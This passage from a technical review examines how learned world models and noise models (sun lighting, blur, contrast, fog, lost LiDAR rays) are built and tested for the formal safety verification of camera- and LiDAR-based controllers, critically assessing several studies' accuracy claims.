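
### Lighting as an input

Akinwande and colleagues allow variation again, but the inputs z that their stochastic world model receives besides the state s are physical quantities. In the color version of a braking task, z is a single number, the altitude of the sun between 0 and 90 degrees. The model works in four steps:

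1. h₀ = reshape(W₀s + b₀). A linear layer turns the state into a coarse feature map, a stack of 4 × 4 grids called channels.
2. h_k = ReLU(BN(ConvT(h_{k−1}))), for k = 1, 2, 3. Each stage doubles the resolution with a transposed convolution, rescales the result (BN, for batch normalization) and sets negative values to zero (ReLU).
3. FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) ⊙ h + β(z). The conditions rescale and shift each channel. Both γ and β are linear functions of z.
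4. g(s, z) = tanh(FiLM(Conv(FiLM(h₃; z)); z)). The model applies step 3 to the last feature map, combines the channels into an image, applies step 3 again and limits the range of the result.

If a low sun gives a channel γ = −0.4 and β = 0.05, a value of 0.5 in that channel becomes 0.35 and a value of zero becomes 0.05. This dulls the whole channel without moving anything in it, so the state controls where things are and the sun controls how they look. Training starts with γ and β at zero, so the model at first depends only on the state. Shadows are probably hard to draw well, because a shadow changes shape as the sun sinks and the model can respond only by strengthening or weakening the eight patterns in its last feature map.

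Akinwande and colleagues chose every operation with the verifier in mind. Linear and convolutional layers multiply by fixed weights and add, which verifiers handle exactly. ReLU and tanh are functions of one variable, which a verifier can enclose between straight lines. After training, batch normalization scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. The alternatives, layer and group normalization, divide by a standard deviation computed from each input, and verifiers can bound that division only loosely.

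The difficult operation is the product of γ and h in step 3, since both are uncertain. If γ lies between γ₁ and γ₂, and h between h₁ and h₂, then (γ − γ₁)(h − h₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

γh ≥ γ₁h + h₁γ − γ₁h₁

and the right-hand side is linear in γ and h. Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure, which is known as the McCormick relaxation. Its largest error on either side is (γ₂ − γ₁)(h₂ − h₁)/4, so halving both ranges cuts the error to a quarter.

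A proof that covers every z then covers every sun altitude from 0 to 90 degrees, to the extent that the model is accurate. The comparison GAN for the gray version of the task has four random inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, and a proof for that range does not correspond to any weather or time of day. The verifier also lets the sun's altitude change at every step, 20 times a second, which makes the proof harder but does not weaken it. The guarantee does not cover night or rain, because sun altitude is the only condition that varies.

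### Fidelity against size

Akinwande and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing generated images with simulator frames they had not used for training, using structural similarity and root mean square error. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Root mean square error is a typical difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

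| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Structural similarity | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.855 | 0.041 |
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.849 | 0.041 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.867 | 0.037 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.904 | 0.032 |
| Braking, gray | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Braking, gray | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
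| Braking, color | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 | 0.191 |
| Braking, color | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 | 0.118 |

On the gray braking task, the GAN's pixel error is only about 12% higher than the world model's, but its structural similarity is far lower. Its images have roughly the right overall brightness but lose the structure of the scene, which a controller needs if it judges distance from the shape of the obstacle ahead.

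The comparison on the color task favours the world model in two ways. The world model received the true sun altitude for each frame, while the GAN had its random inputs set to the middle of their range. The test frames also came from the same batch of simulations as the world model's training data, whereas the GAN's training data are unpublished and may show different scenes. The sun altitude cannot explain the whole gap, because the gray world model did not receive it and still did much better than its GAN. The taxiing comparison is fairer, since all the models were trained on the same set of runway images and the simplified GAN's training data even included the test frames. The world models still did better, though the smallest one did so only narrowly.

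All of these frames come from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet trained their model on images from a real camera, and there is no formal guarantee that the model matches what a real camera would produce.

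## Learning models of blur, contrast loss and fog

Once engineers have a model of the clean environment, they can train a second network, the noise model, to add benign degradations to that model's output. The world model of Akinwande and colleagues doesn't need a second network for lighting, because the sun's altitude is one of its inputs. Blur and contrast loss are the easiest degradations to learn, since a short formula can generate as much training data as needed. Fog also has established equations, but they require the distance to every object in view, and there is still little evidence that they match real fog.

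### Training a noise model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a severity parameter δ, preferably a physical quantity such as visibility in metres, and its range.
2. Make or collect pairs of clean and degraded measurements that cover the range.
3. Train a small network to produce the degraded measurement from the clean one and δ.
4. Measure the error on new data.
5. State the range of δ in which the error was acceptable, and limit any safety claim to that range.

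Waite and colleagues did this for mountain car, the simulated hill-climbing task. They took the 2,000 clean images from the environment model's training set and made 40 new versions of each, 20 with altered contrast and 20 with blur. With the clean images, this gave 82,000 training images.

They changed the contrast with a standard Python image library, which moves every pixel y towards or away from the image's average brightness m:

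y_contrast = m + δ_c (y − m)

The library then clips values to between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 turns the image uniformly gray, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles every difference from the average. Training used factors from 0.3 to 2.

To imitate blur, they overlaid the clean image at position p with fainter images of the car a distance δ_b to either side:

y_blur = 0.5 g_c(p − δ_b) + g_c(p) + 0.5 g_c(p + δ_b)

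The weights add up to 2, so the sum must be rescaled to between 0 and 1. The range for δ_b was 0 to 0.3. Since the background is the same in all three images, only the car changes, and at high settings it looks like one solid car with two ghost images instead of a continuous smear. The range is also very large for motion blur, because the car's top speed is 0.07 per step and it needs more than four steps to travel 0.3.

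The blur network and the contrast network each have 601 inputs (600 pixels and the severity), a single hidden layer of 50 units, and 600 outputs, for a total of 60,700 weights and offsets per network. Training used the same loss as the clean image model, plus a penalty on large weights. The hidden layer reduces the whole image to 50 numbers, which is enough here because the clean images differ only in the position of the car. A network this narrow would probably lose most of the detail in a street scene.

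### Fog on a camera

Fog weakens the light that travels from an object to the camera. It also adds light of its own, because the droplets scatter daylight into the lens. If a pixel has brightness J in clear weather and shows an object d metres away, its brightness in fog is

I = J t + A (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

This is Koschmieder's law. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, the airlight A is the brightness of the fog itself, and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance d at which t falls to 5%, which happens when βd = ln 20, or about 3, so visibility is roughly 3/β.

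With β = 0.06 per metre, visibility is about 50 metres. For objects 30 metres away, t = exp(−1.8) = 0.165. Suppose A is 0.75, and a black car and a white van at this distance have brightnesses of 0.1 and 0.9 in clear weather. In the fog, the car has a brightness of 0.643 and the van 0.775. The difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.132, which is 16.5% of the original contrast, and both vehicles appear light gray.

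The mountain car contrast model changes every pixel by the same factor, so it cannot represent this kind of fog. A factor of 0.3 would be right for objects 20 metres away, but objects at five metres keep 74% of their contrast. A noise model for fog therefore needs both the clean image and the distance at each pixel. If the engineers know the scene's geometry, they can calculate these distances from the state, which the noise model of Waite and colleagues also takes as input.

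A simulator can provide the distances too. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to create about 133,000 moments of traffic, each in clear weather and in three densities of fog. Such matched versions are hard to get from real recordings, because light and traffic change along with the fog.

To add fog to a real photograph, engineers have to estimate how far away each part of the scene is. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, first tried a method that fills the gaps in LiDAR data, but it placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, which would have left the sky too clear. They switched to a network that estimates distance from a single image. It handles the sky better, but its average error on a standard driving dataset was about 15%, compared with 5% for the LiDAR method. If the network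 overestimated the distance to an object at 30 metres by 15%, the object would keep 12.6% of its contrast instead of 16.5%.

A program that adds fog to an image also needs a value for the airlight. Mohamed and Huang measured it in more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog. In one collection, the average was about 0.64 in red, green and blue. In another, it was 0.85 in red and green and 0.88 in blue. Fog is nearly colorless because its droplets scatter all visible wavelengths about equally. If a program takes the airlight from a clear blue sky, the fog comes out blue, so Mohamed and Huang use a gray airlight and restrict its brightness to the measured range.

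In 440 comparisons, people judged Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog more realistic than an earlier method's 93% of the time. But this realism did not help object detectors. Detectors trained only on synthetic fog and tested on 1,140 real foggy images scored 0.063 with a single fog density and 0.059 with a mixture, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector trained only on clear images scored slightly higher, at 0.065.

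This result is weak evidence against the fog law, because the training and test images also came from different cameras and places. Those differences may matter much more than the fog, since a detector trained on real fog from the same collection as the test images scored about 0.255 on a held-out part of that collection. The result does show that making fog look realistic does not guarantee that networks will respond to it as they would to real fog.

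### Fog on a LiDAR

A laser pulse passes through the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. An echo from distance R therefore keeps only exp(−2αR) of its clear-weather strength, where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient and plays the same role as β. The fraction left is the square of the camera's transmission at the same distance. For the three densities that Panwar and colleagues used, this gives:

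| α or β, per metre | Visibility | Camera contrast left at 30 m | LiDAR echo left at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 165 m | 58% | 34% |
| 0.030 | 100 m | 41% | 17% |
| 0.060 | 50 m | 17% | 3% |

In the densest fog, the simulated LiDAR returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

In 2021, Hahner and colleagues combined this weakening with the fog's own echo in an algorithm that adds fog to a scan recorded in clear weather. For each point at distance R₀ with measured intensity i, it works as follows:

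1. It weakens the object's echo to i × exp(−2αR₀).
2. It calculates the fog's echo at intervals of ten centimetres between the scanner and the object. Fog at distance r contributes in proportion to exp(−2αr)/r², apart from a correction very close to the scanner, where the receiver sees only part of the beam.
3. If the fog's strongest echo is weaker than the object's, the point stays where it is with its reduced intensity.
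4. Otherwise, the algorithm moves the point to the distance of the fog's strongest echo, multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Without this factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the scanner.

The fog's echo comes mainly from the first few metres, so it hardly depends on how far away the object is. The object's echo is proportional to exp(−2αR₀)/R₀². With α = 0.06, moving the object from 15 to 30 metres makes its echo about 24 times weaker. The greater distance accounts for a factor of four and the fog for a factor of six. This is why false returns appear mostly in directions with nothing solid nearby.

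Hahner and colleagues tested the algorithm by training five detectors with and without simulated fog. The clear and foggy scans came from the same dataset, which avoids the biggest problem in the camera study. Training with simulated fog improved all five detectors' car detection in real dense fog. On scenes of moderate difficulty, the weakest detector's score rose from 35.2 to 39.1 out of 100 and the strongest's from 46.0 to 47.4. However, a cruder fog model raised the weakest detector's score to 38.2, so better detection is not a sensitive test of whether the physics is right. Hahner and colleagues also gave every surface the same reflectivity and chose its value to match one scanner's foggy scans, so anyone with a different scanner would need to recalibrate it.

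Nothing has clearly replaced this algorithm for ordinary scans. Mohamed and Huang still used it in 2026, as did Panwar and colleagues. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead learns echo intensities from real recordings, but it covers only snow and rain.

The algorithm's main weakness is that it assumes fog is equally dense everywhere. In patchy fog, the exponent 2αR becomes twice the sum of the attenuation along the ray. A five-metre bank of fog with α = 0.36 weakens an object's echo as much as 30 metres of uniform fog with α = 0.06. But the fog's own echo comes from the bank, which may be right in front of the object, rather than from the air around the scanner.

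The newest simulator, by Ikeda and colleagues, places a drifting plume of uneven fog in a three-dimensional scene. It traces light that scatters several times, which the 2021 equations leave out, and then models the detector. Each pixel has N cells that can register single photons. If a pixel receives λ photons on average in a nanosecond, each ready cell fires with probability 1 − exp(−λ/N) and then cannot fire again for a short time. A strong echo from the fog can therefore suppress the echo of an object just behind it.

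The simulator outputs the full record of light received over time along each ray, because a single distance discards too much. In Ikeda and colleagues' hardest real measurements, the vehicle produced the strongest echo for only 11.6% of the rays aimed at it. They have not yet published detection results, so it is unclear whether the simulated fog is accurate enough to train a detector. Their real data also cover only artificial fog and vehicles 10 to 20 metres away. Tracing light paths is too complicated for today's verifiers, so the simulator is more likely to be useful as a source of training data for a small network.

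### Measuring the error

Testing a noise model by comparing its images with real ones pixel by pixel can favour images that are worse for a controller. Suppose a model draws a thin black post one column too far to the left. The image is then wrong in two columns, the one where the post should be and the one where it is. If the model leaves the post out, only one column is wrong, so the pixel distance is smaller. But the shift would hardly affect a controller, which might drive into a post that is missing from its image.

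Panwar and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested programs that remove fog from images. They measured pixel error as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. In light fog, a modern network they had trained on their own data reached 26.4 decibels. A method from 2009 that needs no training reached 13.0, so its squared pixel error was about 22 times larger. Yet a vehicle detector scored 0.627 on the older method's images and 0.609 on the network's. It scored 0.561 on the untreated foggy images, even though these were closer to the clear originals than the older method's images were. The older method probably helped because it exaggerates contrast, which makes the outlines of vehicles easier to find.

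Waite and colleagues therefore compare what the system does with the real and the modelled measurement. Let y be a real degraded measurement and ŷ the noise model's version for the same state and severity. They define three measures:

- **Error in estimated state:** the average of ‖h_e(y) − h_e(ŷ)‖, where h_e is the network that estimates the state.
- **Error in control:** the average of ‖h_c(y) − h_c(ŷ)‖, where h_c is the controller. If it steers at 5 degrees on the real scan and 7 degrees on the modelled one, the error is 2 degrees.
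- **Number of unsafe runs:** the number of crashes or other failures in the recorded runs, compared with the number in simulated runs with the noise model.

The first two measures evaluate each measurement separately, so they can miss small errors that always point the same way and slowly push the car off course. Counting unsafe runs can reveal this drift, but a precise count takes many runs, and equal totals can hide different failures. For example, if a real car crashes in the corner in five of ten runs and a simulated one crashes on the straight in five of ten, their counts would match.

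An estimator that copes well with blur will give nearly the same answer whether the modelled blur is right or wrong, so an inaccurate noise model can still get a good score. Engineers can check for this by repeating the test with the noise model switched off. If the error stays just as small, the test can't show whether the noise model is accurate. Even a meaningful score applies only to the estimator or controller in the test.

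For mountain car, Waite and colleagues measured the error in estimated position. The estimator has three hidden layers of 20 units and was trained on both clean and degraded images, so the system needs no denoiser. (Panwar and colleagues also found that training a detector directly on foggy images worked better than removing the fog first.) Across 2,000 simulated drives with varying noise, the estimates from real and modelled images never differed by more than 0.09, which is 5% of the track's length (−1.2 to 0.6). Blur caused more of the large errors than contrast did.

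Waite and colleagues consider this accurate enough to make a safety proof meaningful, which is plausible but not certain. The figure of 0.09 is only the largest error they observed, so larger ones are possible, and the proof does not account for any such error. An error of 0.09 is also almost half the width of the range of starting positions in the proof, −0.59 to −0.4. The "real" images in this test came from the simulator and the same formulas as the training images, so the test shows that the networks reproduce the formulas well, but not whether the formulas describe a real camera.

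### Combining degradations

Poor light and motion blur can affect a camera image at the same time. Waite and colleagues modelled this case by passing the output of one noise model to the other, without training a third network. Both networks had been given only clean images in training, so the second one received a new kind of input. The combination worked about as well as the single models only over a narrower range, with contrast factors from 0.5 to 2 and blur from 0 to 0.15. This range covers 44% of the combinations that the two original ranges allow.

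In the paper's appendix, the description of the combined model applies blur before contrast, but the equations for the full system apply contrast first. With the exact formulas, the order makes no difference unless a pixel reaches the limit of 0 or 1.

For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.9 in the clean image and 0.5 in both shifted images. In this example, the average brightness is 0.5 throughout, the contrast factor is 2, and the blur formula's result is halved to bring it back into range.

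- **Blur first:** the blurred value is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.7. Doubling its difference from 0.5 gives 0.9.
- **Contrast first:** doubling the difference turns 0.9 into 1.3, which the library cuts to 1. The other two values stay at 0.5. Blurring then gives 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Without the cut-off, both orders would give 0.9. Contrast factors below 1 never push a pixel past the limits, so the order matters only when the contrast increases. (The trained networks may still disagree at lower contrast, because each order gives the second network a different unfamiliar input.)

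In a real camera, the detector adds up all the light that arrives during the exposure, and the total is cut off only if it exceeds what the detector can record. A model of blur and lighting should therefore apply the limit once, at the end. Unfamiliar inputs are also easy to address in a simulator, by training on images that combine both degradations. With 20 levels of each, 2,000 positions would give 800,000 images, and a random sample would probably be enough.

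### A blur model from the manufacturer

Waite and colleagues chose their own blur formula, but sometimes a better one is available. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) study an airborne wildfire detector from the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The maker of its infrared sensor supplies a blur function, and laboratory measurements indicate that the function's error is negligible compared with the sensor's own noise.

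A new fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends almost entirely on how the optics spread its light. Manufacturing differences make this spread vary slightly between sensors. The function ψ(x, y, σ) takes the fire's position (x, y) within the central pixel and a blur parameter σ, and returns the light that falls on each pixel of a 5 × 5 patch. Multiplying the result by the fire's intensity I gives the final patch.

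The function includes operations that neural network verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a network to imitate it, using exact patches calculated for sampled combinations of x, y, σ and I. The network has hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, 25 outputs and 18,521 parameters. A fixed layer then adds the network's patch to the middle of a real 25 × 25 pixel background image, and the result goes to the detector together with an earlier frame. The verifier therefore considers only four uncertain numbers for each background, instead of hundreds of uncertain pixels.

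The network has to learn the effect of intensity from examples, even though intensity just multiplies the patch. Refaeli and colleagues could have trained it on the other three inputs and multiplied its output by intensity afterwards. That would have made the effect of intensity exact, but the verifier would have had to bound a product of two uncertain quantities, which it can do only approximately.

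The network's error on validation data was below the sensor's noise floor, and Refaeli and colleagues conclude that it is negligible. This is reasonable for typical inputs but not proven, because the error could be larger for input combinations between the sampled ones. An error below the noise floor can also matter when a fire is only just detectable. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but the network makes the same error whenever it receives the same inputs, so it could consistently make a faint fire look slightly easier to detect than it is.

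Refaeli and colleagues leave verifying the blur network to future work. One option would be a grid test like the one Santa Cruz and colleagues used for their position estimator. That would require a limit on how quickly the manufacturer's function can change, which may be hard to obtain because the function comes from a simulation. If the test produced a maximum error for each pixel, the proof could allow every pixel in the patch to vary by up to that amount. This would add 25 uncertain numbers to the original four, and most of the blur proofs already run out of time.

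## Using a classifier to model abrupt LiDAR corruption

A generative network is suited to modelling blur and contrast loss but not lost laser rays, which make LiDAR readings jump. Waite and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which rays the scanner will lose at each position of the car. The classifier is small enough to verify and reproduces the recorded scans well, but there is little evidence of how it performs on new ones.

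### From recorded scans to a noise model

The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the car's pose (its position and heading) for each recorded scan.
2. Calculate the clean distance for every ray from the pose and the positions of the walls.
3. Label a ray as corrupted if its real and clean distances differ by more than a threshold.
4. Train a classifier that takes the pose and the clean scan and outputs a label for each ray. Mistakes on corrupted rays count four times as much, because these rays are rarer.
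5. To simulate a degraded scan, keep the clean distance for every ray that the classifier leaves unmarked and set the others to five metres, the maximum range.

As an example, suppose the estimated pose puts the racing car in the middle of the hallway, pointing straight ahead. The far wall is 2.5 metres in front, and the inner corner of the right turn is one metre ahead and 0.75 metres to the right. In reality, the car points three degrees further right, and a metal panel on the far wall deflects three rays. With a threshold of half a metre, the 21 rays get these labels (distances are in metres, and positive angles point left):

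| Ray | Clean | Real | Gap | Corrupted? | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rays, −115° to −46° | 0.75–1.04 | 0.75–0.99 | up to 0.05 | No | Clean value |
| −34.5° | 3.03 | 1.23 | 1.80 | Yes | 5.00 |
| −23° | 2.72 | 5.00 | 2.28 | Yes | 5.00 |
| −11.5° | 2.55 | 5.00 | 2.45 | Yes | 5.00 |
| 0° | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | Yes | 5.00 |
| 11.5° | 2.55 | 2.53 | 0.02 | No | 2.55 |
| 23° | 1.92 | 2.19 | 0.27 | No | 1.92 |
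| Eight rays, 34.5° to 115° | 0.75–1.32 | 0.75–1.44 | up to 0.11 | No | Clean value |

The ray at −34.5 degrees is wrongly labelled as corrupted. The scanner correctly measured the side wall just before the corner, but because of the small error in heading, the clean model calculated the distance to the far wall, past the corner. Setting this ray to five metres increases the error from 1.80 to 3.77 metres. Since a lost ray can only read too long, engineers could avoid this mistake by labelling a ray as corrupted only when its measured distance is longer than the clean one.

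Waite and colleagues chose the threshold that made the modelled scans as close as possible to the real ones in the training data. This should limit such mistakes, but no single threshold is ideal for every ray, because overwriting a ray helps only if its real reading is closer to five metres than to the clean distance. The reading must be above 3.75 metres if the clean distance is 2.5 metres, but only above three metres if the clean distance is one metre.

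The extra weight in step 4 also affects which rays the model loses. Suppose the scanner loses a certain ray on a fraction q of its visits to a pose. If the classifier outputs p for this ray, the average training loss is

−4q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 4q/(1 + 3q). This exceeds one half when q is more than 20%. If one half is the cut-off for marking a ray, a well-trained classifier therefore marks every ray that the scanner loses on more than a fifth of its visits. Without the extra weight, it would mark only rays lost on more than half of them. For a safety model, it makes sense to err on the side of too much corruption, although more lost rays do not always make driving harder.

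### Five classifiers and 115 drives

The training data come from 115 real drives that Ivanov and colleagues recorded in the bare hallway, about ten for each of their twelve controllers. The recordings contain full scans but not the car's pose, so Waite and colleagues estimated it with a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about the pose and moves each one according to the car's dynamics. It then favours the guesses whose clean scans best match the real scan.

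The filter relies on the same clean LiDAR model that is later used to identify corrupted rays. If several rays fail together, they can pull the estimated pose away from the true one, and healthy rays may then look corrupted. The full scan has 1,081 rays, so a few failures should have little effect, but a large metal surface can affect many neighbouring rays at once.

Waite and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes. Each has 24 inputs (three for the pose and 21 for the clean scan) and 21 outputs, which gives the following numbers of weights and offsets:

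| Hidden layers × units | Weights and offsets | Scans with every ray correct | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 25,000 | 61% | 3,700 |
| 4 × 100 | 35,000 | 77% | 2,312 |
| 5 × 100 | 45,000 | 87% | 1,485 |
| 6 × 100 | 55,000 | 98% | 774 |
| 6 × 200 | 210,000 | 100% | 594 |

The control error (the difference in steering between real and modelled scans) falls by 84% from the smallest classifier to the largest. It has no stated unit, so only the trend is informative.

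Accuracy on whole scans is a much stricter measure than accuracy on single rays, and a more useful one, because one wrong ray can change the steering. If errors on different rays were independent, a classifier that got 99.3% of rays right would get about 86% (0.993^21) of 21-ray scans entirely right, but only about one in 2,000 scans with the full 1,081 rays. The 5 × 100 classifier used in the safety proof is close to the 21-ray estimate. It gets 13% of scans wrong, which would be about nine scans in a seven-second drive with 70 commands.

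Even the largest classifier, which labels every scan correctly, leaves some control error. The model gives unmarked rays their exact clean distance, while the real readings differ slightly from it. It also sets every marked ray to five metres, whatever the scanner reported. A bigger classifier cannot remove these errors, because they come from the labels and the overwriting rule.

Some errors are also much larger than the average. For the controller in the safety proof, the average difference in steering was small, but the largest difference on some recorded drives was 30 degrees, the full range from hard left to hard right. At top speed, hard steering turns the car by about eight degrees between commands, so such an error can change the heading by 16 degrees in a tenth of a second. The car may recover from one such error in the middle of the hallway, but perhaps not from one next to the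 inner corner.

### No held-out test

Waite and colleagues trained the classifiers on all 115 drives because they had so few, which left none for testing. The accuracies in the table therefore show how well each classifier fits its training data. At one scan per command, 115 drives of seven seconds give about 8,000 scans and 169,000 ray labels. The largest classifier has more weights and offsets than there are labels, so it may have memorized them.

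Waite and colleagues plan a cross-validation study, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Consecutive scans are often nearly identical, so splitting them at random could let a classifier do well by memorizing the neighbours of each test scan. It would be better to leave out whole drives, or all drives by one controller, since different controllers take different lines through the turn.

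A comparison of crash rates provides some independent evidence. Waite and colleagues ran all twelve controllers in simulation with each of the five classifiers and counted the safe runs. They argue that this effectively serves as a test, because the simulated cars drift away from the recorded poses. This is partly true, but the simulated hallway is the same, and the real crashes in the comparison come from the drives that trained the classifiers. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for ten real runs:

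| Controller | Real safe rate | 95% interval | Simulated safe rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | 0% | 0–31% | 8–25% |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | 20% | 3–56% | 20–43% |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | 80% | 44–97% | 82–97% |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | 80% | 44–97% | 62–75% |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | 40% | 12–74% | 84–89% |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | 0% | 0–31% | 27–32% |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | 90% | 55–99.7% | 64–100% |
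| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | 90% | 55–99.7% | 74–92% |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | 90% | 55–99.7% | 72–100% |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | 90% | 55–99.7% | 95–100% |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | 90% | 55–99.7% | 78–98% |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | 90% | 55–99.7% | 86–100% |

For eleven of the twelve controllers, the 5 × 100 classifier's simulated rate falls inside the interval. The third DDPG controller with 128 units is borderline. It never finished a real run safely but was safe in 29% of simulated runs. If 29% were its true rate, it would still fail ten runs in a row about 3% of the time, so sampling error could explain the difference.

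The model clearly fails to predict the safety of the second DDPG controller with 128 units, which was safe in four of ten real runs but in 84 to 89% of simulated ones. Even if its true rate were 84%, the chance of four or fewer safe runs in ten would be only about 1 in 500. Across all twelve controllers, the chance of seeing at least one result this extreme is still only about 2%. This controller appears only in the paper's appendix. The main text compares just four others and describes the numbers of crashes as "very close".

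Ivanov and colleagues' much cruder model, which deletes five rays at random, did better on the problem controller, with 51% of simulated runs safe. Across the four controllers they simulated this way, the safe rates were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the 5 × 100 classifier. Without the problem controller, the two methods are about equally accurate. The sample is small, and Ivanov and colleagues designed their deletions to resemble a scan that had caused a real crash. Still, these results give no evidence that learning where rays fail predicts crashes better than deleting rays at random.

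### One pattern for each pose

The random deletions may have worked better on that controller because they vary from run to run. The classifier always produces the same pattern at a given pose because the pose determines the clean scan. If the controller can handle that pattern, it will pass every time, even if slightly different patterns would make it crash.

With the cut-off at 20%, a ray that the scanner loses on 15% of visits never fails in the model, while one that it loses on 25% of visits always does. The model can also get combinations of lost rays wrong. Suppose the scanner loses exactly one of two neighbouring rays on each visit, and loses each equally often. The classifier will mark both as lost, so the model produces a pattern that never occurs and omits the two that do.

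*The Reality Gap in Robotics (2025)*, a survey of differences between simulated and real robots, says that real sensor noise depends on the state and is correlated in time. The classifier represents the dependence on the state, but it doesn't use earlier scans. If a person with a shiny bag stands in the hallway for three seconds, the same rays may fail for 30 scans in a row, which can't be predicted from the pose.

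A safety proof that uses this classifier therefore applies only to the hallway where the car recorded the data, with the metal surfaces in the same places. Waite and colleagues also end the proof 2.5 metres from the left wall of the first hallway, measured along the second, because the real data end at about that point and the model is unreliable beyond it. A verifier could cover more patterns by considering both cases for each doubtful ray, lost and not lost, but five doubtful rays already give 32 combinations in a single step.

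### The denoiser

Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that coped with missing rays, so Waite and colleagues kept an existing controller and put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and about 4,300 parameters. They trained it on real scans paired with clean scans calculated for the same poses.

The modelled loop contains both the noise model and the denoiser, while the real car would need only the denoiser. The classifier takes the car's pose as input, but the denoiser receives only the scan. In the example above, it would have to infer from the remaining rays that the three readings of five metres should be about 2.5 to 2.7 metres.

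This is possible because the walls are always in the same arrangement, but relying on that arrangement also limits where the denoiser is safe to use. The denoiser can distinguish a lost ray from a real opening only by the layout of the training hallway. In a different building, it might fill a real opening with a wall. It might also erase a box on the floor, since no clean scan in its training data contained one.

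The simulated crash rates above do not include the denoiser, so they don't measure how well it works. The main evidence for it is the safety proof, which covers only patterns from the noise model. Both networks learned from the same 115 drives, so a pattern missing from these recordings is missing from the denoiser's training and from the proof. Waite and colleagues leave experiments on a real platform to future work. One useful experiment would be to drive the car with and without the denoiser, both in the original hallway and after moving the reflective surfaces.

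### Later models of missing returns

Driving simulators also need a model of missing returns, because perfect scans contain far too many points. In *LidarDM (2024)*, simulated scans without missing returns had twice as many points as real ones. The model most similar to the racing-car classifier is in *A Probabilistic Formulation of LiDAR Mapping with Neural Radiance Fields (2024)*, which also trains a network to predict whether each ray returns. Most other recent models differ in what they attach the corruption to, whether they model rays jointly, and whether the result is random.

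*LiDAR-RT* (Zhou, Fu et al., 2024) models the corruption as a property of surfaces. It rebuilds a recorded street from many small, soft-edged discs, each with its own probability of losing a ray. The probability is e^a/(e^a + e^b), where a and b are learned scores for "lost" and "returned" that vary with the viewing direction. This is closer to the physics, because a metal panel loses rays only at certain angles. It should also transfer better to new sensor positions than the racing-car classifier, which has to learn separately which rays the same panel affects at each pose.

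*LiDAR4D* (2024) describes predictions made separately for each point as "noisy and unreliable", so it passes the complete scan through a second network, a U-Net, which corrects the pattern of missing returns as a whole. *GS-LiDAR* (2025) does the same and adds a learned correction for the scanner's own tendency to lose rays. *URL-Sim* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still uses a U-Net, combined with learned probabilities for each disc. A network that processes all rays together can learn whether two neighbouring rays fail together. A single network with 21 outputs, like the racing-car classifier, can share information between rays, but its training loss scores each ray separately.

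*SimULi (2025)* compares methods for predicting whether a ray returns and lists accuracies from 82.3% to 94.6%, the highest being for the simulator from Zhou and colleagues. If errors were independent, 94.6% accuracy per ray would leave only 31% of 21-ray scans without a mistake. That is far below the racing-car results, but those came from one hallway, and street scenes are much more varied.

*A Unified Generative Framework for Realistic Lidar Simulation in Autonomous Driving Systems (2023)* uses a network to predict the probability that each ray goes missing, then draws at random to decide which rays to drop, so the pattern can differ between scans from the same pose. A ray with a 15% probability goes missing in about 15% of those scans, whereas it would never go missing if the more likely outcome were always used. This randomness suits statistical testing better than a proof, which would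 have to cover every combination of lost rays.

In *DRUM*, Miyawaki, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model trained on real scans to generate whole patterns of missing returns. They trained a network on simulated scans with different kinds of missing returns, then scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it located cars and pedestrians in real scans. The network scored 1.7 when its training scans had no missing returns, 40.2 when points were deleted at random at the average real rate, and 46.7 when the diffusion model generated the missing returns. As with the racing car, crude random deletion gave most of the improvement. The diffusion model takes about eight seconds per scan, and its 285 million weights make it far too large for today's verifiers of closed-loop systems.

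*Instant LiDAR* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a vehicle detector on scans from several simulators, each built from recorded drives. On scans from NuRec, an existing method that fits each scene separately, the detector scored 0.569 at moments used for fitting, 0.445 at held-out moments from the same drives, and 0.247 with the sensor moved three metres to the left. The held-out moments were hardly more difficult, since the detector's score on real scans fell only from 0.692 to 0.671. On scans from the paper's new method, the detector scored 0.516, 0.524 and 0.434 in the same three tests. Scores at the fitted moments alone would have made NuRec look like the better simulator, and those are the only kind of scores available for the racing-car classifier.

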